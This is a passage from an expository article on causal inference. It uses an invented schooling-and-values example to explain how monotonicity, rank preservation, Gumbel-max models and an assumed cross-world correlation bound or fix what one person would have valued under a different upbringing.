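If Ana was an independent child, we have nearly answered the question. Very few such children would put community first after communal schooling, so not knowing which ones they are leaves little doubt about Ana. If she was a cooperative child, her range is wider than before and lies entirely above the old one. This is possible because the old range was for an average over both kinds of children. If nobody knows how Ana did on the test, other children's results still lower her upper bound from 50% to 46%.

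The most useful characteristics are therefore those that make a value very rare or very common after one of the upbringings. But using more characteristics divides people into smaller groups, which makes the estimates less precise. If 10% of 50 independently sampled pupils held the value after communal schooling, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, as large as the width of Ana's range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) also derives narrower bounds from such characteristics and discusses how to choose them with the accuracy of the estimates in mind.

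Data on events after a child starts school can also help, but only with a causal graph that shows how those events relate to the other variables. *Causes of Effects* (2021) develops a way to calculate bounds for individuals from population data and a graph, and describes these bounds as often very informative. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even an incomplete graph can rule out some of the possible populations.

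A graph can help if, for instance, schools in the trial influence the value only by making teenagers more likely to join a volunteer group. In this example, half of pupils join one after ordinary schooling, and 90% do after communal schooling. Of those who join, 65% come to put community first, compared with 15% of those who don't. These rates reproduce the trial's 40% and 60%. Ana never joined a group, so communal schooling would have changed her value only if it had led her to join and joining had then changed her mind.

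After ordinary schooling, 50 in every 100 pupils don't join. At least 40 of those 50 would have joined after communal schooling, which gives a probability of 80% to 100%. Without joining, 85 in every 100 people would lack the value, and between 50 and 65 of those 85 would hold it if they joined, which gives a probability of 59% to 76%. If the background factors behind joining are independent of those behind the value, we can multiply the two probabilities. Ana's range is then 47% to 76%, instead of 33% to 100%.

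The improvement is only as reliable as the graph. Sociable teenagers may be more likely both to join groups and to care about their community, in which case we can't multiply. Schools probably also influence values in other ways, such as through lessons and friendships.

### Values measured by degree

One might expect an exact score to tell us more about Ana than a yes or no. For bounds, the opposite can happen. In the graded version of the trial, where average scores are 0 after ordinary schooling and 0.5 after communal schooling, Ana scores −1. We can place her in a broad or a narrow group of people with similar scores and ask what that group's average could have been after communal schooling:

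| Scores after ordinary schooling | Share of pupils | Possible average after communal schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 60% | −0.15 to 1.15 |
| −1.1 to −0.9 | 5% | −1.6 to 2.6 |
| −1.01 to −0.99 | 0.5% | −2.4 to 3.4 |

The trial shows how many people would get each score after communal schooling, but not which people would get it. A group containing 60% of pupils can't all be in the top 5%, but a group containing only 5% of them can. As we describe Ana's score more precisely, fewer pupils match the description, so the trial puts looser limits on what their average could be after communal schooling.

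Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, prove that it isn't enough to assume people respond smoothly, so that a small difference in temperament makes only a small difference to the result. They assume that scores have a lowest and a highest possible value, that there is no confounding, and that at least two background factors influence the score. Under these assumptions, the expected score of someone like Ana after the other treatment could be anything from the lowest value to the highest, even if the equations are perfectly smooth.

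Their argument treats each person as a point in a square whose two sides represent two background factors, such as sociability and contrariness. The people who would score exactly −1 after ordinary schooling form a curve across the square. The scores after communal schooling divide the square into bands, and the area of each band is the share of people who would get those scores. Because a curve has no area, we can smoothly bend the bands around it until almost everyone on it falls into the highest band, while every band keeps its area and the trial's results stay the same. Smoothness keeps neighboring points similar, but two people on the curve may be far apart because they have the same score for different reasons.

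One of the paper's examples shows that a person's exact score without a treatment may not narrow the range of scores they could have had with it. Two background factors, U_1 and U_2, are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The score is U_1 + U_2 − 1 without the treatment and U_1 − U_2 + 1 with it. Someone who scores exactly 0 without the treatment, which is the average, must have U_2 = 1 − U_1, so their score with it would be 2U_1. That could be anything from 0 to 2, the entire range, and it averages 1. A rival model that fits the same data gives an average of about 1.11. An exactly average score fixed the expected counterfactual when we assumed normal distributions, but it doesn't here.

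Data can narrow the answer more for a whole population than for one person. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, derive the narrowest possible bounds for several measures of how much a treatment's effects vary from person to person. In our graded trial, the standard deviation of the individual effects must lie between 0, if everyone gains 0.5, and 2, if communal schooling reverses everyone's rank. So the trial limits how much the effects of communal schooling can vary across people, even though it sets no limit on the change in Ana's values.

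To get a useful range for an individual, Melnychuk and colleagues limit how sharply the curves in the square can bend. The curvature reflects how nonlinearly the background factors interact with the treatment. A lower limit gives a narrower range, but even straight lines leave much uncertainty. If we cut off the most extreme scores in our graded trial, their formula for straight lines puts Ana's expected score after communal schooling between about −0.6 and 1.6. She might have remained well below the average for ordinary pupils or ended up well above the average for communal ones.

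For any other limit on the curvature, they say, exact bounds are computationally infeasible, so they approximate the bounds with a neural network. They consider limited curvature realistic for many models in physics and medicine. A reasonable limit is much harder to choose for the way temperament and schooling combine to form a person's values, and we can't learn it from a trial, because changing the curvature doesn't change the trial's results.

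## What follows if an upbringing moves everyone the same way or keeps their ranking?

Researchers usually add an assumption about order to get a single answer for one person. They may assume that an upbringing never moves two people in opposite directions, or that it keeps people's ranking on a scale the same.

### Nobody turns against the value

Monotonicity is the assumption that the upbringing turns nobody against the value it promotes. For Ana's schools, this means Y_1 ≥ Y_0 for every person, so nobody belongs to the response type that would hold the value only without communal schooling.

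In the trial, this makes Ana's probability one third, as the table of three populations showed.

This is the lowest probability that fits the trial. For each person who lost the value in communal schools, one more would have to gain it to keep the total there at 60%. Only people who, like Ana, lack the value after ordinary schooling could gain it, so each loss would raise her probability.

If Ana's parents chose her school, under monotonicity the answer is again the lower end of her range, 25%. Tian and Pearl prove that their lower bound is always the exact answer under monotonicity.

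Monotonicity restricts the function g but doesn't change the arrows of the causal graph. Heckman and Pinto criticize Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for deriving the effects of interventions from a graph, because it cannot use assumptions like this one.

### What data can refute

If monotonicity is true, the share of people who hold the value in ordinary life must lie between the trial's two figures:

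P(Y_0 = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y_1 = 1).

People who would hold the value with or without communal schooling always count towards the middle figure, and those who gain it from communal schooling count only if they had that schooling. In our example the three figures are 40%, 50% and 60%, which is consistent with monotonicity.

Suppose the survey had found that 50% of adults from ordinary schools put community first, rather than 20%. The middle figure would then be 65%, which is too high because communal schooling would not move everyone toward the value. Among children whose families chose ordinary schools, 50% hold the value now but only 40% would hold it after communal schooling, so at least one in ten of them would lose it, perhaps because their parents knew which school suited them.

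Information about the children can also show that monotonicity fails. In the imaginary population of sociable and contrary children, all the sociable ones hold the value after ordinary schooling, but only 75% do after communal schooling. A trial that recorded sociability would reveal this drop, even though the overall share rises by 20 points. In that population Ana's probability was 50%, not one third.

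Passing these tests does not confirm the assumption. Tian and Pearl prove that whenever the figures satisfy the inequalities, some monotone model fits them, but other models fit them as well. In one of the populations that matched our survey and trial, 20% of the people from ordinary-school families turned against the value.

A trial can give weak evidence about the particular people who took part. Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, imagine a doctor who randomly picks three of six smokers and offers to pay them for quitting. The doctor worries that money may weaken some patients' own motivation. Two of the three who get the offer quit, and so does one of the other three.

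Suppose the offer stops nobody from quitting, and two patients would quit either way, two would quit only with the offer and two would never quit. The draw then gives this result only if it puts one patient from each pair in each group, which happens in 8 of the 20 possible draws. If instead four patients would quit only with the offer and two only without it, 12 of the 20 draws give this result, which makes the result one and a half times as probable as in the first case.

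Christy and Kowalski call such evidence weak, and it concerns only these six patients. If we treat them as a random sample from a larger population, every mixture of response types with the same two quitting rates predicts the data equally well.

### Children who rebel

Strict upbringings are a hard case for monotonicity. Suppose 70% of people would be devout after a strict religious upbringing and 50% after a relaxed one. Daniel had strict parents and has no faith. Would he have been devout if they had been relaxed?

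Daniel had a strict upbringing and is not devout. Under monotonicity, he would certainly not have been devout after a relaxed upbringing either, because anyone who would be devout after a relaxed upbringing would also be devout after a strict one. That seems far too confident, since Daniel may have left the church because his parents forced him to go every week. If 10% of people would be devout only after a relaxed upbringing, they make up a third of the 30% who are not devout after a strict one, so the probability that Daniel would have been devout after a relaxed upbringing is one third.

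The same rebels also affect the calculation for people who had a relaxed upbringing and are not devout. The probability that such a person would have been devout after a strict upbringing is 20/50, or 40%, under monotonicity, but 30/50, or 60%, if 10% of the population are rebels. In both cases, the trial would show 70% devout after a strict upbringing and 50% after a relaxed one.

The monotonicity assumption does less harm when an upbringing succeeds with nearly everybody, because few people can then be rebels. It is also more believable for a program that gives children an opportunity than for one that pressures them, because children may resist pressure.

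Researchers could look for rebels by asking teachers, before a program starts, which children tend to defy instructions. If the program caused fewer of those children to hold the value, monotonicity would be false. If it didn't, some of them might still be rebels, offset by others who gained the value.

### Monotonicity and chance

Monotonicity can fail even if no child reacts against a school. In the earlier example, the university assigns room-mates by lot. If Ana has the same room-mate in both histories, communal schooling never makes anyone lose the value, and her probability is one third. If the university instead draws again for the second history, someone who had an inspiring room-mate after an ordinary school might have had a cynical one after a communal school and lost the value by accident.

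Watson and Beckers therefore propose a weaker assumption for models in which chance remains after every background factor is fixed. Under stochastic monotonicity, communal schooling never lowers anyone's *probability* of holding the value:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1, u) ≥ P(Y = 1 | X = 0, u) for every u.

Ordinary monotonicity is much more demanding in such models. It requires that, for each kind of person, the value be either certain after communal schooling or impossible after ordinary schooling. Otherwise, chance could give the same person the value in the ordinary school but not in the communal one.

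The weaker assumption passes or fails the same test as the stronger one, but it gives a range of answers that starts at the answer under ordinary monotonicity. When Ana's parents chose her school, Watson and Beckers' formula gives 25% to about 44%, compared with 25% to 50% without the assumption.

A simple population reaches the upper end. Of 100 people from families like Ana's, 20 would certainly lack the value after ordinary schooling and hold it after communal schooling. The other 80 each have a one in four chance of holding it after either kind of schooling, and the two outcomes are independent. After ordinary schooling, the 20 and 60 of the others lack the value, making 80 people in all. If those 80 had instead had communal schooling, all of the 20 and a quarter of the 60 would hold it, which is 35 out of 80, or 44%.

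If a lottery chose Ana's school, the same formula gives a range of one third to two thirds, instead of the earlier one third to 100%. The 60% from the version with a new room-mate falls within this range.

### Values with more than two levels

Monotonicity gives a single answer for Ana only because we treated her value as a yes or a no. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) considers outcomes with several ordered levels, such as "not important", "important" and "very important". Monotonicity narrows the bounds there, but getting a single answer requires another assumption. For scores on a continuous scale, *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) bounds the probability that someone with a high score after a treatment would have had a low one without it. Monotonicity can reduce the upper bound but doesn't change the lower one.

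In the graded version of the trial, Ana scores −1 after ordinary schooling. If communal schooling lowers nobody's score, she would have scored at least −1 under it. She might have gained nothing or a great deal, as long as everyone's gains average 0.5.

### Keeping the same rank

Rank preservation is the assumption that a person would hold the same rank on a value scale under either upbringing. Let F_0(y) be the share of pupils who score y or less after ordinary schooling, and F_1(y) the share who do so after communal schooling. Someone who scores y after ordinary schooling has the rank F_0(y). To have the same rank after communal schooling, that person needs a score y* for which F_1(y*) = F_0(y). Solving for y* gives

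y* = F_1⁻¹(F_0(y)),

where F_1⁻¹ converts a rank back into a score.

About 16% of ordinary pupils score −1 or less, so Ana is at about the 16th percentile. Among communal pupils, whose average is 0.5, that percentile is one standard deviation below the average, or −0.5. Ana would have valued community more than she does now, but still less than the average ordinary pupil does.

In this example everybody gains 0.5, because the two distributions have the same shape. If communal schooling also made pupils more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, Ana would have scored 0 and gained 1. A pupil who scores 2 after ordinary schooling would have scored 1.5 and lost 0.5. Pupils can therefore keep their ranks even when schooling moves their scores in opposite directions.

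If we reduce the scores to yes or no, however, rank preservation implies monotonicity. With a cut-off of 0.25, the top 40% hold the value after ordinary schooling and the top 60% do after communal schooling, so the 20% in between gain it and nobody else changes. If we know only that Ana lacks the value, she could be anywhere in the bottom 60%, and the probability that she would have held it after communal schooling is again one third. That probability is zero if we also know that she scores −1, because this puts her well below the 20% who change.

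As De Lara's drug example showed, a trial cannot refute rank preservation if it records only schooling and scores. Refuting it is sometimes possible if the trial also records other facts about the children.

Suppose half of the pupils are only children and half have siblings. Both groups average 0 after ordinary schooling. After communal schooling, the only children average 1 and those with siblings still average 0. The typical pupil with siblings is then at the 50th percentile in the ordinary schools but at about the 31st in the communal ones, which could not happen if every child kept the same rank.

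Researchers could still assume that people keep their rank within each group. Ana, who has siblings, would then have scored about −0.9 instead of −0.5, provided the spread within each group leaves the overall results almost the same as before. Dividing pupils by temperament or income could give other answers, so the assumption needs to specify the group in which people are ranked.

Rank preservation would hold if a single quantity, such as general concern for others, determined who cares more about community in every environment. It can fail when more than one trait matters. A sociable, contrary child might care more about community than a child who is neither after ordinary schooling, but less after communal schooling. Melnychuk and colleagues object similarly to medical models with a single background factor, noting that cancer depends on genes, nutrition, lifestyle and much else. Values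 probably have at least as many hidden causes.

### Equations that reveal the background factor

Rank preservation follows from a wide class of equations, including an average plus a background factor. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) analyze this class in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*. Each equation in it is invertible in the background factor U, meaning that for a given upbringing, each score comes from exactly one value of U. Anyone who knows the equation, Ana's schooling and her score can work out her U and then compute the score she would have had after the other schooling.

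They prove that we don't need to know the equation if two conditions hold. U must be independent of the upbringing, which a lottery ensures. A higher U must also either raise the score after every upbringing or lower it after every upbringing.

The proof follows the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. If a higher U raises scores, Ana's U ranks at 16% among ordinary pupils, as her score does. U is independent of schooling, so it has the same distribution among communal pupils, and her U ranks at 16% there too. Her score after communal schooling would therefore also rank at 16%, which corresponds to −0.5. If a higher U lowers scores, her U ranks at 84% in both groups, and her score still ranks at 16%.

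So every equation that meets the two conditions and fits the trial gives the same answer, F_1⁻¹(F_0(y)). A researcher who replaces a straight line with a neural network that meets both conditions may fit the scores better, but still assumes that Ana keeps her rank.

The assumption suits some subjects well. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues apply it to streaming video, where U is the capacity of the slowest link in the network and more capacity always means a faster download. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for people's values.

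Invertibility alone is not enough to determine what a pupil would have scored under different schooling. The paper takes an example from *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman, 2023), in which U is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Applied to schools, the example has two models, and in both the score after communal schooling is U. The score after ordinary schooling is U − 1 in the first model and −U in the second, so both models spread ordinary scores evenly between −1 and 0. If a pupil scored −0.9 after ordinary schooling, U is 0.1 in the first model and 0.9 in the second, so the pupil would have scored 0.1 in a communal school under the first model and 0.9 under the second.

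Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman show that two invertible models that fit the same data agree on every counterfactual only if they match the same people across upbringings, although they may label those people differently. Here the models' labels, U, are the same for communal pupils, but for ordinary pupils one model's U is 1 minus the other's, so the two models match each ordinary pupil with different communal scores.

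Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, ask whether a higher U must work in the same direction everywhere. In physical systems it often doesn't. The same small disturbance may move an object one way or the other, depending on how a robot is touching it. Their models are triangular, so the variables come in a fixed order and each variable's equation takes the earlier variables and one new background factor as inputs. Each equation must be invertible, but its direction may change with the context.

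They prove that counterfactuals are still identifiable within a class of such models if any two models that fit the data differ only in how they label the background factors, and the relabeling is the same in every context. A common direction is therefore not essential. For example, if we somehow knew that communal schooling reversed everyone's rank, we could compute that Ana would have scored 1.5.

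But a trial does not provide this knowledge. Under Tan and colleagues' condition, the class cannot contain both a model that keeps ranks and one that reverses them, and the data do not show which one to drop.

Assuming the wrong direction can produce large errors. In simulations where the direction flips at a threshold, a method that assumes a common direction had a mean squared error of 0.73, compared with 0.16 for the researchers' method. They could measure these errors because they had written the equations that generated the data, which nobody can do for Ana.

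### Choosing what to put first

People may also rank more than two things against one another. Suppose the trial asks adults what they put first in life:

| Puts first | After ordinary schooling | After communal schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Community | 40% | 60% |
| Career | 40% | 20% |
| Faith | 20% | 20% |

Economists often describe such choices with the logit model. Each option j has an appeal v_j + g_j, and a person picks the option with the greatest appeal. The first part, v_j, is the same for everyone with the same upbringing. The second part, g_j, is a random term that stands for personal taste. If the random terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the right, the share of people who choose option j is

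e^(v_j) / (the sum of e^(v_k) over all options k).

Setting each v_j to the logarithm of the observed share reproduces the table exactly.

Oberst and Sontag (2019) use this Gumbel-max model in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* to ask how individual hospital patients would have fared under different treatment. They change the v_j to fit the other treatment but keep each person's random terms the same. For Ana, her personal taste for career, community and faith is then the same in both histories, while the school changes how much each appeals to pupils in general.

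Ana puts her career first. In the Gumbel-max model, nobody switches *to* career because of communal schooling, since career's share falls by the largest factor. The 20% who put career first after communal schooling therefore all come from the 40% who do so after ordinary schooling, which gives Ana a 50% chance of being one of them. The shape of the Gumbel distribution determines the other probabilities, which are 42% that she would have put community first and 8% that she would have put faith first.

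Choice data cannot show whether each person's random terms would stay the same in the other history. The logit model predicts the same share of people choosing each option whether the terms stay the same or are drawn again. If they are drawn again, Ana's probability of putting community first would be 60%. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish their mechanism from any other that produces the same shares.

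They defend it with a principle called counterfactual stability. If a person picks option i after one upbringing, another upbringing can make them switch to option j only if it multiplies j's share by more than i's. Communal schooling multiplies the share for community by 1.5, for faith by 1 and for career by 0.5. Ana might therefore have switched to community or faith, but nobody who puts community first after ordinary schooling would have switched.

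Stability does not settle the answer either. Suppose we place the options along a line, give each a stretch as long as its share, and give every person a fixed position. Changing the school moves the boundaries and leaves the people where they are. Oberst and Sontag use a four-option example of this kind to show that the order of the options can change the answer, and the same thing happens here:

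| What stays the same for Ana | Community | Career | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her position on a line running community, faith, career | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Her position on a line running community, career, faith | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Her Gumbel terms | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| Nothing (new random terms) | 60% | 20% | 20% |

All four rows fit the trial, and the first three also satisfy stability. On the first line, communal schooling moves the boundary between community and faith past the people who put faith first, so they put community first instead. It also moves the boundary between faith and career past half of those who put career first, so that half puts faith first, and nobody switches from career to community.

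If the only options are putting community first or not, stability is enough to settle the answer. Communal schooling multiplies the share of people who put community first by 1.5 and the share who don't by two thirds. Stability then implies monotonicity, which here means that nobody who puts community first after ordinary schooling would have lost that value with communal schooling. It follows that someone who doesn't put community first after ordinary schooling would have done so after communal schooling with probability one third.

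In the logit model, the school adds the same amount to the appeal of community for every pupil. The model therefore rules out contrary children, for whom communal schooling makes community less attractive.

### Several values at once

A person holds several values, and there is no natural way to rank people on several scores at once. Suppose Ana scores −1 on community and 1 on tradition, while another pupil scores −0.5 and 0.5. Ana is lower on community but higher on tradition, so neither pupil ranks above the other. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend their condition about direction to outcomes with several dimensions.

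One solution is to take the values in turn. We keep a person's rank on the first value, then their rank on the second among people with the same score on the first. The result can depend on which value comes first.

Suppose that after ordinary schooling, scores for community and tradition both average 0 and are unrelated. After communal schooling, the average community score is 0.5 and the average tradition score is still 0, but the scores now have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because the school teaches that the two values belong together. All scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

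If C and T are a person's scores for community and tradition after ordinary schooling, taking community first gives these scores after communal schooling:

C* = 0.5 + C

T* = 0.6C + 0.8T

Taking tradition first gives

T* = T

C* = 0.5 + 0.6T + 0.8C

The factor 0.8 keeps the standard deviation at 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Both pairs of equations reproduce the averages, the spread and the correlation, so no trial of the two schools could distinguish one pair from the other.

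A third method treats the values equally. It matches people's scores in the two histories so that the average squared change is as small as possible. For Ana, the three methods give:

| Method | Community | Tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Community first | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Tradition first | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Smallest average change | −0.1 | 0.6 |

With the cut-off of 0.25, Ana would have put community first according to the second method but not according to the other two.

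A causal order could justify one of the first two methods. If community influenced tradition but not the reverse, it would make sense to start with community. Tan and colleagues' theorem assumes such an order. But Petit's second analysis of British data found that conservation and self-transcendence influence each other. Also, Schwartz's circle of values represents a person's priorities as a direction, and we could describe that direction with a different pair of axes.

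The third method needs a common unit for the scales, though not an order. If we treated one point on the tradition scale as equal to three points on the community scale, minimizing the average change would match people differently. We cannot learn from a trial how many points on one scale are equivalent to a point on the other.

Richer data can reduce the number of possible matches. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove a further result for outcomes with several dimensions. It requires researchers to record a variable, such as family background, that shifts the distribution of the background factors in enough different ways. The background factors must also be independent of the upbringing among people with the same family background. A model that matches people differently would then have to fit the results for every kind of family, and under the theorem's conditions no such model can.

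They tested this with computer-generated ellipses. Each ellipse had two hidden dimensions, and the method was used to infer the rest of the ellipse from one point. With a recorded variable of the required kind, the average error was about 1%. When the researchers assigned the viewing angle at random and fitted an invertible model without that variable, the error was about 600%, so randomization did not make up for the missing variable.

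The theorem also requires an upbringing that varies continuously, such as hours of communal work per week, and exactly as many background factors as outcomes. If Ana's scores for community and tradition depend on her genes, her friends and a serious illness at nine, those two scores are not enough to recover all three factors.

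## What follows if a person's actual and counterfactual values are linked to a known degree?

If people keep their rank, Ana's score after ordinary schooling determines her score after communal schooling. If we instead match her with a communal pupil from the same background, her own score doesn't affect the estimate. The link between her two scores is probably somewhere between these extremes, because lasting traits would have influenced her values after either kind of schooling without fully determining them. The cross-world correlation, ρ, measures the strength of this link among people with the same measured characteristics. After choosing a value for ρ, we can use Bodik's method to estimate one person's counterfactual score and a range around it.

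### From a correlation to an estimate

Suppose that the two potential preferences are jointly normal. We can split a person's score after communal schooling into a part that depends on the score after ordinary schooling and a remainder, R:

Y_1 = μ_1 + b(Y_0 − μ_0) + R

We choose b so that R is uncorrelated with Y_0. The covariance of Y_0 and Y_1 is ρσ_0σ_1 and the variance of Y_0 is σ_0², so b is ρσ_0σ_1/σ_0², or ρσ_1/σ_0. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. Ana's actual score therefore carries no information about R, which averages zero, and the formula from the earlier section follows:

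E(Y_1 | Y_0 = y) = μ_1 + ρ(σ_1/σ_0)(y − μ_0).

The remaining uncertainty comes from R, which has variance σ_1² − b²σ_0² = σ_1²(1 − ρ²) and therefore standard deviation σ_1√(1 − ρ²).

In the graded trial, the averages are 0 and 0.5, both standard deviations are 1, and Ana's actual score is −1. Her score after communal schooling would have been:

| Cross-world correlation ρ | Expected score | Standard deviation | 90% range |
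|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | exactly −0.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −1.4 to 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.1 to 2.1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0 | exactly 1.5 |

With real data, Bodik first estimates an average and a 90% range after each kind of treatment for people with the same measured characteristics. Any good prediction method will do for this step. The ratio of the two ranges' widths replaces σ_1/σ_0 in the formula. Bodik then takes the range for the other treatment, moves it to the new estimate, and multiplies its width by √(1 − ρ²). If the scores are jointly normal and ρ is right, this is the narrowest range that contains the true score 90% of the time in a large sample. In a small sample, the estimated averages may be wrong and a high ρ would make the range too narrow, so Bodik widens it.

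A wrong ρ causes an error that more data can't remove. If the true correlation is ρ and we assume r, the average squared error in our trial is

1 − ρ² + (r − ρ)².

Suppose the true correlation between people's actual and counterfactual values is 0.6. Assuming 0.6 gives an error of 0.64, assuming 1 gives 0.80, and ignoring people's actual scores gives 1. A rough guess at the correlation is therefore better than ignoring the scores, as long as the guess is positive and less than twice the true correlation. But if the true correlation is 0.3, assuming 0.8 gives an error of 1.16, which is worse than ignoring the scores.

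Bodik's simulations show the same pattern. In one setting with a true correlation of 0.5, the error was 1.63 when ρ was set correctly and 1.80 when guesses of ρ were off by up to 0.5. On real data about newborn twins, where the correlation was assumed, one of the competing methods did as well as Bodik's or slightly better.

### The correlation behind common shortcuts

Adding the average effect of communal schooling to Ana's actual score gives an estimated counterfactual score of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which assumes a correlation of 1. With a correlation of −1, the formula gives 1.5 because everyone's position is reversed, although Bodik writes that this leads to the same rule as a correlation of 1. Another shortcut is to use the average for communal pupils with her characteristics, 0.5, which assumes a correlation of 0.

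Adding the average effect gives the best prediction for everybody only if the slope in the formula, ρσ_1/σ_0, equals 1. This corresponds to a correlation of 1 only if scores are equally spread out after both kinds of schooling. If communal schooling halved the spread, ρ would have to be 2, which is impossible, so adding the average effect could not be the best prediction for everybody under any correlation.

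Predicting a pupil's counterfactual score from the correlation also requires specifying the joint distribution. Suppose that communal schooling would add 0.5 to the score of every pupil who scores within 1.54 of the average after ordinary schooling. For more extreme pupils, it would move the score to the same distance on the other side of the average, then add 0.5. Scores still follow the same normal distribution in each school, and the cross-world correlation is almost exactly 0. The formula for jointly normal scores gives Ana an expected score of 0.5, but in this population she would certainly have scored −0.5. Bodik therefore treats the normal joint distribution as a modelling choice that no data can confirm.

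For a value that people either hold or don't, the correlation is enough. Let a be the share of people who hold the value either way. With the trial's 60% and 40%, the covariance of the two potential preferences is a − 0.24 and each has a variance of 0.24, so ρ = (a − 0.24)/0.24. The probability that Ana would have held the value is (0.6 − a)/0.6, which simplifies to

0.6 − 0.4ρ.

The correlation cannot exceed two thirds here, because at most 40% of people can hold the value either way. At that maximum, the answer is one third, the same as under monotonicity.

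### A shared trait and separate influences

To judge what value of ρ is plausible, we can ask which influences on a person's values would have been the same in both histories. Bodik, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects*, use a simple model:

Y_0 = μ_0 + H + e_0

Y_1 = μ_1 + H + e_1

H is a trait, such as general concern for others, that affects the score equally after either upbringing. The terms e_0 and e_1 cover influences that are specific to one upbringing, and all three are independent. H is the only thing that the two scores share, so their covariance is Var(H). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

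ρ = Var(H) / √[(Var(H) + Var(e_0))(Var(H) + Var(e_1))].

If H accounts for 60% of the variance after each kind of schooling, ρ is 0.6. Bodik's 2026 paper omits Var(H) from the denominator of this formula. With the same numbers, that version would give 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Chance events can belong either to the part of the model that both histories share or to the part that differs between them. Suppose lasting traits account for 60% of the variance, room-mates and other chance events for 20%, and reactions to the particular school for the other 20%. If Ana would have had the same chance events in both histories, ρ is 0.8 and her expected score is −0.3. If the chance events in one history would have been independent of those in the other, ρ is 0.6 and her expected score is −0.1.

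The model can't produce a negative correlation because it assumes that H works in the same direction in both schools, which might not be true of a trait like contrariness. Bodik and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden trait may interact with the treatment in ways that weaken or reverse the correlation. They regard a positive correlation as a natural starting point when stable traits matter under both treatments, but not as a general rule.

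We can also choose ρ by considering how much the effects of schooling differ between people. In the graded trial, the variance of the individual effects is 2(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.6, the effects have a standard deviation of about 0.9 around the average gain of 0.5, and about 29% of pupils would score lower after communal schooling than after ordinary schooling. Someone who finds that share too high should choose a larger ρ, such as 0.9, which gives a share of about 13%.

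### When people share all of the noise

An additive-noise model assumes that nothing is specific to one upbringing:

Y := f(X) + U

Here U is the same in both histories, so everyone gains f(1) − f(0) and ρ is 1. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that in models of this kind, the data and the causal graph together determine each person's counterfactual. The proof assumes that the graph has no loops, that researchers observe every variable except the noise terms, and that the noise terms are independent of one another. It also requires finite averages, continuous functions and a counterfactual within the range of situations the data cover.

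Two additive models that fit the same data must predict the same averages, so their functions can differ only by a constant. For example, one model of our trial might have f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 0.5, which makes Ana's U equal to −1. Another might have f(0) = 0.2 and f(1) = 0.7, which makes her U −1.2. Both give her a counterfactual score of −0.5, because the constant cancels out.

If U is all that varies between pupils in the same school, scores must have the same spread and shape in both schools, so a trial that found different spreads would refute this model. Equal spreads would not confirm it, since every row of the table for Ana has them.

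Han and colleagues also prove that adding the average effect among people with the same measured characteristics gives the exact counterfactual, provided that the upbringing did not affect those characteristics. We could use Ana's temperament at four, but not her friends at sixteen, because her school influenced who they were.

Without a trial, uncertainty about the graph can leave several answers even when the noise is additive. Han and colleagues construct an example with three normally distributed variables, each pair of which has a correlation of ½. The variables could be weekly hours of communal work, sociability and concern for community. Any of the six possible causal orders fits the data. Suppose a person had done one standard deviation more communal work:

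| Causal order | Change in concern for community |
|---|---|
| Concern for community comes before work (three orders) | None |
| Work comes first (two orders) | ½ of a standard deviation |
| Sociability, then work, then concern for community | ⅓ of a standard deviation |

Han and colleagues trained a neural network to report all of these answers with their probabilities instead of choosing one graph. With 1,000 observations, its predictions came close to the correct mixture. The probabilities depend on how likely each order seemed beforehand, and the researchers treated all six as equally likely. A trial of communal work could narrow the choice, because the average effect differs between the rows and in the model everyone's effect equals the average.

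### What detailed measurements can show

Researchers sometimes have detailed information about a few participants and only basic facts about the rest. Bodik and colleagues use such information to set a lower limit on ρ. Suppose some of the children in our trial took a thorough temperament test, W, before they started school. Let m_0(W) and m_1(W) be the average scores of children with a given test result after ordinary and communal schooling. By the law of total covariance,

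Cov(Y_0, Y_1) = Cov(m_0(W), m_1(W)) + E[Cov(Y_0, Y_1 | W)].

The trial gives the first term on the right, because that term depends only on averages for groups of children. The other term is the link that remains among children with the same test result. Nobody can observe it, but it is limited because a covariance can't be larger in absolute value than the product of the two standard deviations.

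Suppose the test explains 40% of the variance after either kind of schooling, and a result that predicts a high score after one also predicts a high score after the other. The first term is then 0.4. The remaining 60% of the variance could add or subtract up to 0.6, so ρ lies between −0.2 and 1. If we assume that the unexplained parts of the scores are not negatively correlated across the two histories, ρ is at least 0.4. Without that assumption, we could show that ρ is positive only if the test explained more than half of the variance.

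In simulations where the leftover parts were negatively related, Bodik and colleagues found that the supposed lower limit could exceed the true correlation.

This method is most useful if Ana has not taken the test herself. If she has, we can compare her with children who had the same result, which improves the estimate of her score. But we then need the correlation among those children, and the test provides no information about it.

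### Where the published correlations come from

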